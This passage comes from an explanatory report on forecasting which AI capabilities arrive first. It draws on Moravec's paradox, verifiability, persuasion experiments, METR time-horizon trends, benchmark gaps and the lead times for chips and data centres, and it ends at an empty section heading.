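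Erdil estimates that a brain uses between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations to learn what it knows by the age of 30. The largest AI models had already used more than that, and far more data, without becoming better than people at everything. Erdil concludes that the brain must have better algorithms for some tasks. These should be tasks where the skill is old and being better at it brought large gains in survival or reproduction. Vision and movement meet both conditions. Abstract reasoning is too new. Basic communication is old but, in Erdil's view, was under little selection pressure until human culture took off, because a good communicator gains little among animals that communicate badly.

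In the threshold model, the training requirement is higher for tasks where AI has to make up for the brain's better algorithm.

Nobody can observe past selection directly, so Erdil suggests using variation between people as a proxy, since heavy selection leaves little of it. Nobody inherits a metabolism ten times as efficient as other people's, but one mathematician may be ten times as productive as another. A large gap between the typical person and the best, after equal training, is a sign that AI will manage the task early. Erdil therefore expected AI to automate the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, writing novels and music, and substantial parts of senior management before car repair, plumbing or surgery. Whether people do a job in person matters less than how much dexterity it needs, and teachers and pharmacists need little even though they work face to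 face.

Erdil acknowledges that the argument assumes evolution still had room to improve. If evolution found the best design for a skill quickly, another hundred million years would have added nothing. The proxy is also weak, because people differ for many reasons. For example, some traders earn far more than others partly because of luck.

A second essay, *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025), provides some support. It says that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation and less than 10 times faster at tasks such as researching and writing a report. We would expect this pattern if AI is moving towards tasks that brains do efficiently. If so, later capabilities would also start out expensive, with a longer wait between the first demonstration and an affordable version. But report-writing systems were only a few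 months old at the time, and new capabilities usually get cheaper.

### Whether the paradox is real

*Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay from the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, objects that nobody has tested the paradox. A test would take a sample of all tasks, measure how hard each one is for people and for AI, and plot the results. Researchers instead remember the tasks that interest them, namely those where people and machines differ. They don't discuss tasks that are easy for both, such as playing noughts and crosses or measuring the brightness of an image, and they pay little attention to tasks that are hard for both, such as picking hit songs or reading undeciphered scripts.

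An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose there are 400 tasks, 100 for each combination of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for AI, so the two kinds of difficulty are uncorrelated. If researchers remember all 200 tasks on which people and AI differ, but only 10 that are easy for both and 10 that are hard for both, the correlation among the remembered tasks is about −0.82. The paradox would then appear to hold, even though it doesn't hold across all 400 tasks.

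This is a good objection to the popular version of the paradox, which holds that whatever is hard for people is easy for AI. A forecaster who reverses the human ranking of task difficulty makes much the same mistake as one who uses it directly.

Moravec's narrower claim, that perception takes far more computation than people realise, holds up better. The essay uses computer vision as a counterexample, since people cited it as a hard problem until deep learning brought a breakthrough in about 2012. But the essay also says that researchers had most of the scientific ideas in the 1980s and made the breakthrough only after they began using graphics chips. Given Moravec's estimate for the retina, a long wait for hardware was to be expected. In Edge's *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec calls it preposterous to think that existing computers were powerful enough for sensing, since human eyes and ears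 process megabytes of raw data every second. The history of vision is evidence against concluding from the paradox that perception would stay out of reach, and the essay warns against taking comfort in the same conclusion about robots.

The essay also questions the evolutionary explanation. The reasoning programs that impressed Moravec worked only in closed worlds with fixed rules, such as stacking blocks. Reasoning about law or science needs common sense, which may rest on the older abilities that, according to the paradox, are hard for machines. In that case, there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that a machine could learn with little compute. This objection has weakened since AI began to speed up AI research, which METR has found happening at Anthropic. Language models seem to have picked up much of the common sense they need from text, without a body.

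### Recorded examples

A model can learn from far more examples than a person could read in a lifetime. Erdil argues that this can make up for a worse way of learning. Software engineers have published enormous amounts of code, whereas managers leave few records that connect their decisions to the results. Language is a recent and heavily recorded skill, which fits the fact that fluent chatbots arrived before capable household robots.

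Data is an imperfect predictor because the supply can change. Developers can pay experts to produce examples, or have models generate them, so a shortage may last only until someone thinks the task is worth the money. Some shortages are harder to fix. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* points out that AI cannot quickly become superhuman at medical reasoning if the limit is existing medical knowledge. Hiring doctors to write up more cases would help with skills that doctors already have, but it wouldn't reveal whether an untested drug works.

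### Results that a program can check

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. This works best for verifiable tasks, whose results a program can check with little compute. For example, a proof checker can confirm each step of a formal proof, and tests can check new code by running it. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), considers verifiability the best predictor of which tasks AI will automate. His conditions are that a model can restart the task, make many attempts efficiently and receive a reward for success.

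Wei's rule in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* is that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. By this rule, legal reasoning should arrive later than mathematics, because a developer can't have a model write millions of legal arguments and immediately find out which ones are good. Chip design should also arrive before contract drafting, because designs can be tested in a simulator.

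Being easy to check doesn't make a task easy to do, however. Anyone can check a forecast of tomorrow's share price by waiting a day, but past prices may contain too little information to make a good forecast. There are also thousands of problems, called NP-complete, where a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but no one knows a fast way to find one in every case. Wei allows for this by limiting part of the rule to tasks that are possible to solve, so the forecaster still has to work out which tasks those are.

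People can also make a task much easier to check by writing an answer key or a set of test cases in advance, as Wei notes. A law firm could write a hundred questions that any sound contract must answer and score drafts against them. A model trained on those scores would learn to satisfy the questions, including any bad ones. A forecaster therefore needs to ask both whether a checker exists and whether anyone has a reason to build one.

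### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Tacit knowledge is skill that people have but cannot easily put into words, such as a mechanic's sense that an engine sounds wrong. A model won't learn it from text. In *Import AI 462*, Clark reports a thought experiment by the journalist Timothy B. Lee. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

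Ajeya Cotra replied to Lee that companies would have a financial reason to train AI on this tacit knowledge through reinforcement learning before it became critical. She added that AI systems might also become good enough at experimenting to work out the missing knowledge themselves. Both replies are plausible for tasks where mistakes waste little time or money. The second is weaker for chip factories, where each experiment takes time and uses expensive machines.

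Tacit knowledge can also leave plenty of traces. Native speakers can't state most of the rules of English grammar, but models learned those rules from what the speakers wrote. A skill is hard to learn from data when there is no record of people doing it, whether or not they could explain it, so much of the problem of tacit knowledge is missing data.

### Scoring 19,000 tasks

In *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, Schaal (2025) built on Erdil's essay to turn these ideas into numbers. Three AI models scored more than 19,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Each task got four scores of 0, 1 or 2, with 2 meaning easiest to automate.

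| Score | What it represents | Example scored 0 | Example scored 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance variance | Weak evolutionary optimisation | Drawing blood | Developing trading algorithms |
| Data abundance | Many digital examples | Adjusting machinery by feel and sound | Debugging software |
| Tacit knowledge | Little experience needed | Inspecting an event venue | Copying paper forms into spreadsheets |
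| Algorithmic efficiency gap | Little advantage for the brain | Repairing plumbing | Writing software documentation |

An occupation's exposure is the average of the four scores over its tasks, with core tasks counting twice. If an occupation has one core task with scores of 2, 2, 0 and 2 and one minor task with scores of 0, 1, 1 and 0, the task averages are 1.5 and 0.5. The occupation's exposure is (2 × 1.5 + 0.5) / 3, or about 1.17.

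Management, science and technical occupations ranked as the most exposed, and maintenance, agriculture and construction as the least. Online merchants, logistics analysts and graphic designers were near the top, and riggers and power-line installers near the bottom. Pharmacy technicians also scored very high, but the three AI models' scores differed more for them than for any other job, and Schaal suspects an error. The ranking fits Erdil's expectations well.

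That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the low rank for manual work was partly built into the models' instructions. These used plumbing as the example of a task where the brain has a large advantage and told the models to give 0 for significant physical manipulation. They also used debugging as the example of abundant data, and Schaal acknowledges that such examples could have influenced the scores. The index has a correlation of 0.72 with an earlier one based on whether GPT-4 could halve the time a task takes, but both rely on language models to rate the same database, so they could share the same mistakes. Schaal did not test whether high-scoring tasks were automated first.

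The most useful finding for a forecaster is that tacit knowledge was negatively correlated with the other three scores. The tasks that looked easiest to automate on those scores tended to be the ones that take years of experience. Equal weights hide this conflict. A forecaster who thinks experience is the main obstacle would put senior scientific work much later than one who thinks the main obstacle is data. The index also has no score for verifiability. It doesn't convert scores into effective compute either, so even a correct ranking would not show how far apart two capabilities are.

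### Persuasion as a test case

Several of these causes could explain why AI for writing and coding arrived early, because both skills are recent in evolutionary terms and people have left huge numbers of examples of each. We therefore can't tell from these cases which cause mattered most. Persuasion is more informative because people who accept the evolutionary argument disagree about whether it is an old skill or a recent one.

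If winning allies, mates and followers has affected reproduction for as long as humans have lived in groups, evolution would have optimised persuasion heavily, and superhuman persuasion should come long after superhuman mathematics. Moravec's landscape, which puts social interaction on the highest peaks, suggests the same order. But Erdil claims that communication faced little selection. If he is right and persuasion is mostly communication, AI should surpass people at it fairly early.

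However, Erdil's reason doesn't easily carry over to persuasion. Clear communication is of little use if nobody else can understand it, but a persuader can benefit even if the audience has no talent for persuasion. Selection would also have favored listeners who resisted it. The evolutionary argument can therefore support either order, depending on a history nobody can measure.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that some outcomes are so unpredictable that no one can predict them much better than people already do. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams of them, at persuading people to act against their self-interest.

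Until recently, the evidence suggested that AI and humans were about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found an average advantage for AI of 0.02 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero. Its search for studies ended in May 2025, and 7 of the 12 comparisons used a single written message instead of a conversation. Results also varied considerably between studies, so the average is weak evidence about the best systems.

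The main experiment in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) had 1,242 participants. Some took a two-choice quiz and earned money for correct answers, while a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to persuade them to choose a particular answer. The human persuaders earned money when they succeeded. Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. When the persuader argued for a wrong answer, the figures were 45.7% and 35.4%. Claude's influence faded during the quiz, while the human persuaders' influence did not.

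### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) examines how persuasiveness depends on compute. The researchers had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models, and measured their opinions before and after. Each tenfold increase in effective compute came with a persuasive effect 1.59 percentage points larger. But two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points because of their later training. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase, matching that improvement through scale alone would take about 160 times as much compute.

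The researchers also made persuasion partly verifiable. They used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. The persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the second model picked the one with the highest predicted effect. With this method, a small open model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, making the model at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o, which had about 50 times the effective compute. For models that large companies had already trained extensively, the average gain was only 0.63 points.

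A survey after a nine-minute chat can show whether a model changed someone's opinion, at least for opinions that can change that quickly. A forecaster in 2024 might have overlooked this and expected persuasion to arrive late because no program could check it. The survey doesn't measure whether the model's claims are true, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

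Telling a model to provide facts and evidence worked better than any of the more psychological strategies. Storytelling did less well, and appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than a plain instruction to be persuasive. Giving the model information about the listener added less than half a point on average.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least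 the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
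| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. The figure for the AI's lead over them uses only the coaching experiment, while the other rows use the AI's average across all three. In the first two experiments, no individual human had a higher estimated effect than the AI.

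The AI lost its lead and did only as well as the coached debaters when the researchers held it to roughly their message length and speed. Normally it wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Under these limits, it also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The number of claims predicted how persuasive each group was better than the number of accurate claims did.

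The experiment supports the early date for superhuman persuasion but not the evolutionary reason for it. AI won because it could produce many relevant claims quickly, which doesn't show that people are poorly optimised for persuading each other. Any persuasive skill that people evolved probably relies on faces, voices, status and long acquaintance, which the debaters couldn't use in a text chat with a stranger. A forecaster who considered only how good people are at persuasion would have missed AI's speed at producing relevant claims.

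"Persuasion" is also too broad to have one place in the order of arrival. If a capability arrives when it is first demonstrated, then AI that persuades strangers by text better than experts can has arrived. These experiments did not test whether AI can do so face to face, or with people who already trust someone else. Lasting persuasion looks further off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to an undetectable level.

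In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children asked people to give the charity part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. At a follow-up four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that events have disproved their predictions about forecasting and persuasion, or soon will. For persuasion, this is only partly right. AI changed people's opinions about 50% more than elite debaters did in short political conversations, so humans are not near the limit of what is possible there. But Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about persuading people to act against their own self-interest, and they had already objected to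 tests based on small donations because people often give to charity voluntarily.

Neither the quiz nor the donation experiment measured the separate capability of getting people to do something they know will hurt them. The quiz came closer, because people who accepted a wrong answer from Claude lost money, but they presumably thought the answer was right.

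## How fast AI is improving in different kinds of task

Once models can do part of a task, forecasters can measure how quickly they are improving at it instead of guessing from the task's features. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with 50% probability. It expresses difficulty as the time a human would need, so forecasters can use it to compare progress across different kinds of work, such as software and office work. AI is much further along in some kinds of task than in others, but the next capability to arrive doesn't always come from the kind that is ahead today.

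### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR uses tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with clear instructions and a program that scores the result. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled professionals attempt a task, and its length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable human times for 29% of its 228 tasks and used an expert's figure for those.

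The AI model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

log-odds of success = β × log₂(h / t)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the log-odds are zero, meaning a 50% chance of success. On METR's original tasks, β averaged about 0.6. With that value, a model with a two-hour horizon would complete about 65% of one-hour tasks, 35% of four-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks.

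A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and AI is usually several times faster at the tasks it completes. METR's tasks need little background, so they are closer to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours than to what an experienced employee could.

Task length is also only a rough guide to difficulty. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

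### Nine benchmarks in 2025

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, extended the method to nine existing benchmarks, or standard tests. The researchers chose benchmarks with public scores for many leading models and some information about how long the tasks take people. Where a benchmark gave only an overall score, they assumed that β was 0.6 and calculated the horizon that would produce that score. They treated Tesla's self-driving software separately, because the time a car drives between failures is already a usable measure.

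| Kind of task | Time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating programs and websites | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving (Tesla) | Measured differently | About 20 months, or 0.6 doublings a year |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful estimate | No meaningful estimate |

A forecaster can convert a gap into a delay by counting the doublings needed to close it. A 50-fold gap is log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 doublings, which take just under two years at four months each. METR likewise put computer use about two years behind. The delay varies considerably across the ranges in the table, from 11 months for a 40-fold gap with a two-month doubling time to three years and four months for a 100-fold gap with a six-month doubling time.

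The conversion also assumes that every doubling is equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's software data and found that tasks that take humans about 30 minutes are only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take about 2. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The time horizon for computer use was roughly two minutes in 2025. If computer-use tasks also get only slightly harder over a similar range, computer use could have caught up faster than the simple calculation implies, but nobody has shown that they do.

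For some tasks, the time a human needs is the wrong measure of difficulty for AI. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes. METR suspects that length matters so little because answering a question takes about as many steps for a long video as for a short one. Epoch AI describes a similar calculation for chess by its co-founder Tamay Besiroglu, which would have given computers a horizon of hours or days in the early 1990s, a figure that would have been wrong by decades if applied to office work.

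### Where each kind of task stands in late 2026

The 2025 figures are out of date. METR's existing software tasks became too easy for the best models during 2026, and in May METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

METR published new results with longer tasks in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in the rest of its title that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete software tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. That is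 faster than Cotra expected early in the year in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, which gave a median forecast of 24-hour tasks by the end of 2026 and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours, roughly a working week.

The doubling time seems more reliable than the horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the assumptions about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time never moved by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That factor equals 1.2 doublings, or less than five months at the current pace, so the error could reverse the order of two capabilities with similar horizons, but not of two whose horizons differ 50-fold.

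The measured rate of improvement depends on which tasks are tested. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that when METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, the estimated doubling time for AI time horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though most of the tasks stayed the same.

AI has moved beyond the mathematics contests that METR used in 2025. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Science questions had stopped giving useful time horizons even earlier, because by 2025 the best models did about as well on questions in the GPQA Diamond benchmark that take people a long time as on the quick ones.

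There seems to be no comparable late-2026 figure for computer use. In 2025 the top system completed 42.5% of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer jobs. People completed about 73%, typically taking less than two minutes per task. Epoch AI expected AI to pass 85% by the end of that year.

Extrapolation doesn't help much because the result depends heavily on the assumed doubling time. If the horizon was two minutes in March 2025 and doubles every four months, it will reach about an hour by November 2026. If it doubles every six months, it will reach only 20 minutes. If it doubles every two months, it will reach 34 hours, which would be almost level with software.

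At the rate Tesla's cars were improving in METR's comparison, they would have improved by a factor of about 1.7 since then, but there seems to be no newer measurement for them either. Slow improvement doesn't necessarily mean a late arrival, since Waymo had already been selling driverless rides for five years when METR made the comparison.

### When trend lines cross

If two kinds of task have the same doubling time, the one that is behind stays behind by the same number of months. If the one that is behind has a shorter doubling time, it eventually overtakes the other.

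Suppose, using invented figures, that AI has a horizon of 100 minutes in financial analysis, doubling every six months, and 2 minutes in computer use, doubling every three months. Computer use starts 5.6 doublings behind and gains two doublings a year on financial analysis, so it catches up after about 2.8 years. Both horizons are then about 83 hours, or two working weeks.

| Length of task required | Financial analysis arrives after | Computer use arrives after |
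|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 1 year 2 months | 2 years |
| 83 hours | 2 years 10 months | 2 years 10 months |
| 500 hours (about three months of work) | 4 years 1 month | 3 years 6 months |

Today's ranking of task types predicts which capabilities will arrive first only until the trend lines cross, so it gives the right order for day-long tasks but not for three-month tasks.

Capabilities can arrive in a different order from today's ranking, even if the trend lines never cross, because some require longer tasks than others. A capability arrives after d × log₂(H / h), where d is the doubling time, H is the horizon it requires and h is the horizon today. Suppose the horizon doubles every four months in both clerical work and software. A clerical job made up of ten-minute computer tasks needs 2.3 doublings from a two-minute horizon, which takes about nine months. A software project of two working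 weeks needs 5.6 doublings from a 100-minute horizon, which takes almost two years. AI would therefore be able to do the clerical job first, even though it is far better at software today.

Reliability requirements can reverse the order again. Epoch AI notes that raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% cut the best horizon of early 2025 from an hour to about 15 minutes. Extending the same curve to 99% gives a horizon of less than a minute, roughly a hundredth of the horizon at 50%. If the clerical job requires 99% reliability and the software project only 50%, perhaps because an engineer will check the result, the clerical job needs another 6.6 doublings. It then takes three years and arrives after the software project.

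The 99% figure is a crude extrapolation. METR doesn't publish horizons at that level because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### Skills that models lack today

AI has recently become much better at some tasks it used to do badly. In 2021 language models made mistakes in simple arithmetic and could write only short pieces of code. Forecasters who assumed, as people often do, that AI would keep improving only at what it already did well would have expected it to take far longer than it did to become capable of mathematical research and software engineering.

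ARC-AGI-3, a more recent example, is a set of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and leading models scored under 1%, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

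A score near zero gives little indication of how far away a capability is. A model that needs eight more months of progress can score the same as one that needs eight years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* similarly notes that its difficulty estimates for new tests are probably too high, because few models do well on them yet.

The gain on ARC-AGI-3 does not mean that every missing skill will arrive within a year. Developers knew about ARC-AGI-3 and could aim at it, and a computer can run and score its games automatically. The 30-percentage-point difference between the two setups also shows that some of the gain came from adapting the software around the model.

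Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence that AI models' patterns of strengths and weaknesses persist in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*. They rated about 19,500 test questions by how much each demands of different mental abilities, then estimated eight abilities of six Google and OpenAI models from their answers. All six models had a similar profile. They were strongest in factual knowledge, language and social understanding, and weakest in planning and in reasoning about objects. Scores varied more between abilities than between models.

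Progress removed only one of the weaknesses that the older models shared. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 on planning, almost two levels above the next best model's 2.37 on the study's six-level scale of difficulty, but reasoning about objects stayed weak. A forecaster looking only at the older models could hardly have known which of the two would improve.

Comparing the models is also more reliable than ranking the abilities, because Prunty and colleagues defined the levels separately for each ability. A level-four demand on memory may not be as hard as a level-four demand on social understanding.

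### One scale of general capability

Forecasting the order would be easy if a single quantity, general capability, determined how well a model does at everything. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tests something close to this idea. Its researchers, mostly at Epoch AI, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted one equation:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope α is high when a benchmark's questions are about equally hard, because scores then rise quickly once models reach that level. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as other models' scores link those tests.

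If the equation were exactly right, benchmarks would reach 50% in order of difficulty, whatever the pace of progress, but the order could change at a higher score. For example, if one benchmark had a difficulty (D) of 2.0 and a slope (α) of 2, and a second had a difficulty of 2.3 and a slope of 5, the first would reach 50% sooner. A score of 90% requires C = D + 2.2 / α, which is 3.1 for the first benchmark and about 2.7 for the second. Leading models were gaining about 0.55 units a year, so the first benchmark would reach 50% more than six months before the second but would reach 90% about eight months after it.

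The single scale fits well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explains 81% of the variation on average. It also explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizons.

The errors follow a pattern, though. Claude models did better than the equation predicts on a coding test and worse on a test of locating photographs, while Gemini models did the reverse, probably because Anthropic and Google had concentrated on different skills. A forecaster could use general capability to predict that models will do well on an easy test long before a very hard one. Using it to predict the order of two similarly difficult tests would be risky if developers care much more about one of them.

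The earlier estimate that training becomes six times as efficient each year is based on the same scale. The researchers compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models. Models in each family were built with the same methods, so differences between them show the effect of computation alone. Capability rose by 0.168 units each time computation grew by a factor of e, about 2.7. Better methods added 0.297 units a year at the frontier. Achieving a year of that gain through computation alone would take about six times as much computation, since e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

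Taken separately, the three families give yearly gains of 5, 4 and 20 times. More importantly for predicting which capabilities arrive first, the estimate is an average over everything the benchmarks cover, so it can't show differences between skills that could reverse a ranking by effective compute. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR measured the recent acceleration at Anthropic on the company's combined benchmark index, so the same limitation applies there.

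Using a general score makes forecasts of individual benchmarks more accurate. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested six methods by fitting each to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones. Some methods predicted a benchmark score directly from training computation or release date. Others first predicted a general measure, either Elo (a rating based on users' votes on chatbot answers) or the main component shared by many benchmark scores. The table gives the typical error for leading models, in percentage points.

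| Starting from | Direct prediction | Through Elo | Through the shared component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

The best method used a general measure and release date rather than computation. Release date may do better because it also reflects improvements in algorithms, which raw computation leaves out. The test included few leading models, and some of its forecasts covered only two months, so it is weak evidence of how well these methods forecast several years ahead.

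Pimpale and colleagues forecast when AI agents would score 90% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, and on Cybench, which tests cybersecurity skills. With the best agent software available, they predicted March 2026 for repair and December 2026 for cybersecurity. With a simple setup, they predicted the reverse order, with cybersecurity in June 2027 and repair in January 2028.

The likely reason is that developers had put far more work into agents that repair software. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with the simple setup and 62% with the best public one. Even with the best setups, the 95% ranges for the two dates overlapped by well over a year. The forecast order therefore depended partly on how much effort developers had put into getting good results from existing models.

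### What benchmarks leave out

Selection bias affects all these trends. Researchers want tests that are cheap to run and score, and developers can easily train models on tasks of that kind, which is also why mathematics and code lead. The tasks for which trends can be measured therefore tend to be those on which AI improves quickly.

METR expects benchmarks to be easier than real work in the same field, and thinks it plausible that designers pick subjects where progress is likely within months. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that the nine benchmarks mostly don't cover. METR also had very few benchmarks with short horizons, so it couldn't tell whether areas where AI is weak usually catch up or stagnate. Without a trend for nursing, forecasters have little basis for applying software's four-month doubling time to it.

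Ordinary work also depends on context that benchmarks supply or remove. Epoch AI gives the example of email. Most messages take much less than an hour to write, and models write well, but a model may lack information such as what two colleagues agreed over lunch or whether the recipient wants the job being offered.

METR's November 2026 update added some tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, none of which METR's staff found useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Two tasks are a small sample, but they resemble choosing a research direction more than most benchmarks do.

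In 2025 METR didn't know how large the gap was between AI performance on benchmarks and on real work, or whether it was growing. Growth in the gap matters more than its size for the order in which capabilities arrive. A constant gap that affects every field equally delays them all without changing their order. If the gap keeps growing in one field, progress on real work there has a longer doubling time than the benchmarks suggest, and the field's trend line may cross another field's.

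Figures from inside AI companies suggest that the gap between benchmark results and real work is large and growing. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% reliability on real work at OpenAI and Google with the horizons that benchmarks imply for the same models. The benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, or about a year and a half at the current pace. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicted.

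Naam derived the benchmark horizons from a general capability index instead of measuring them directly, so errors in that conversion could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. Even if the conversion made the benchmark horizons five times too long, the corrected figures would still be more than six times as long as the horizons on real work.

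## How chips, power and data centres affect the order

A company needs chips to train a model and more chips to run it, so a capability can exist in a laboratory long before most people can use it. When chips, power or data centres are scarce, new capabilities arrive more slowly, those that need a lot of computation per task stay expensive, and companies have to choose which work gets their chips. A slower pace usually doesn't change the order in which capabilities arrive, but running costs and companies' choices can.

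### How long it takes to get more chips

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that larger investments in computing power have longer lead times, the waits between planning a project and putting it to use.

| What the company has to do | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
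| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in investment adds roughly a year to the time a project takes, but individual projects vary a lot. Elon Musk's company xAI finished the first part of its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while Meta's planned Hyperion site will probably take four or five years.

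Long lead times slow growth because investors don't want to commit everything at once. If they paid for a thousandfold expansion and the models earned little, they would lose an enormous amount, so they are more likely to pay for a tenfold expansion, see what it earns and then decide on the next one. Each round takes longer than the last. OpenAI's compute was worth about $15 billion in 2025 and was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, it would have reached a trillion dollars in about 2030, but Epoch AI moved that date to about 2035 to allow for lead times.

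The delay would be shorter if investors could judge a project's returns before it was finished, or if builders applied for permits before they had the money. Epoch AI accepts that lead times might grow only half as fast as it estimated.

### The build-out in 2026

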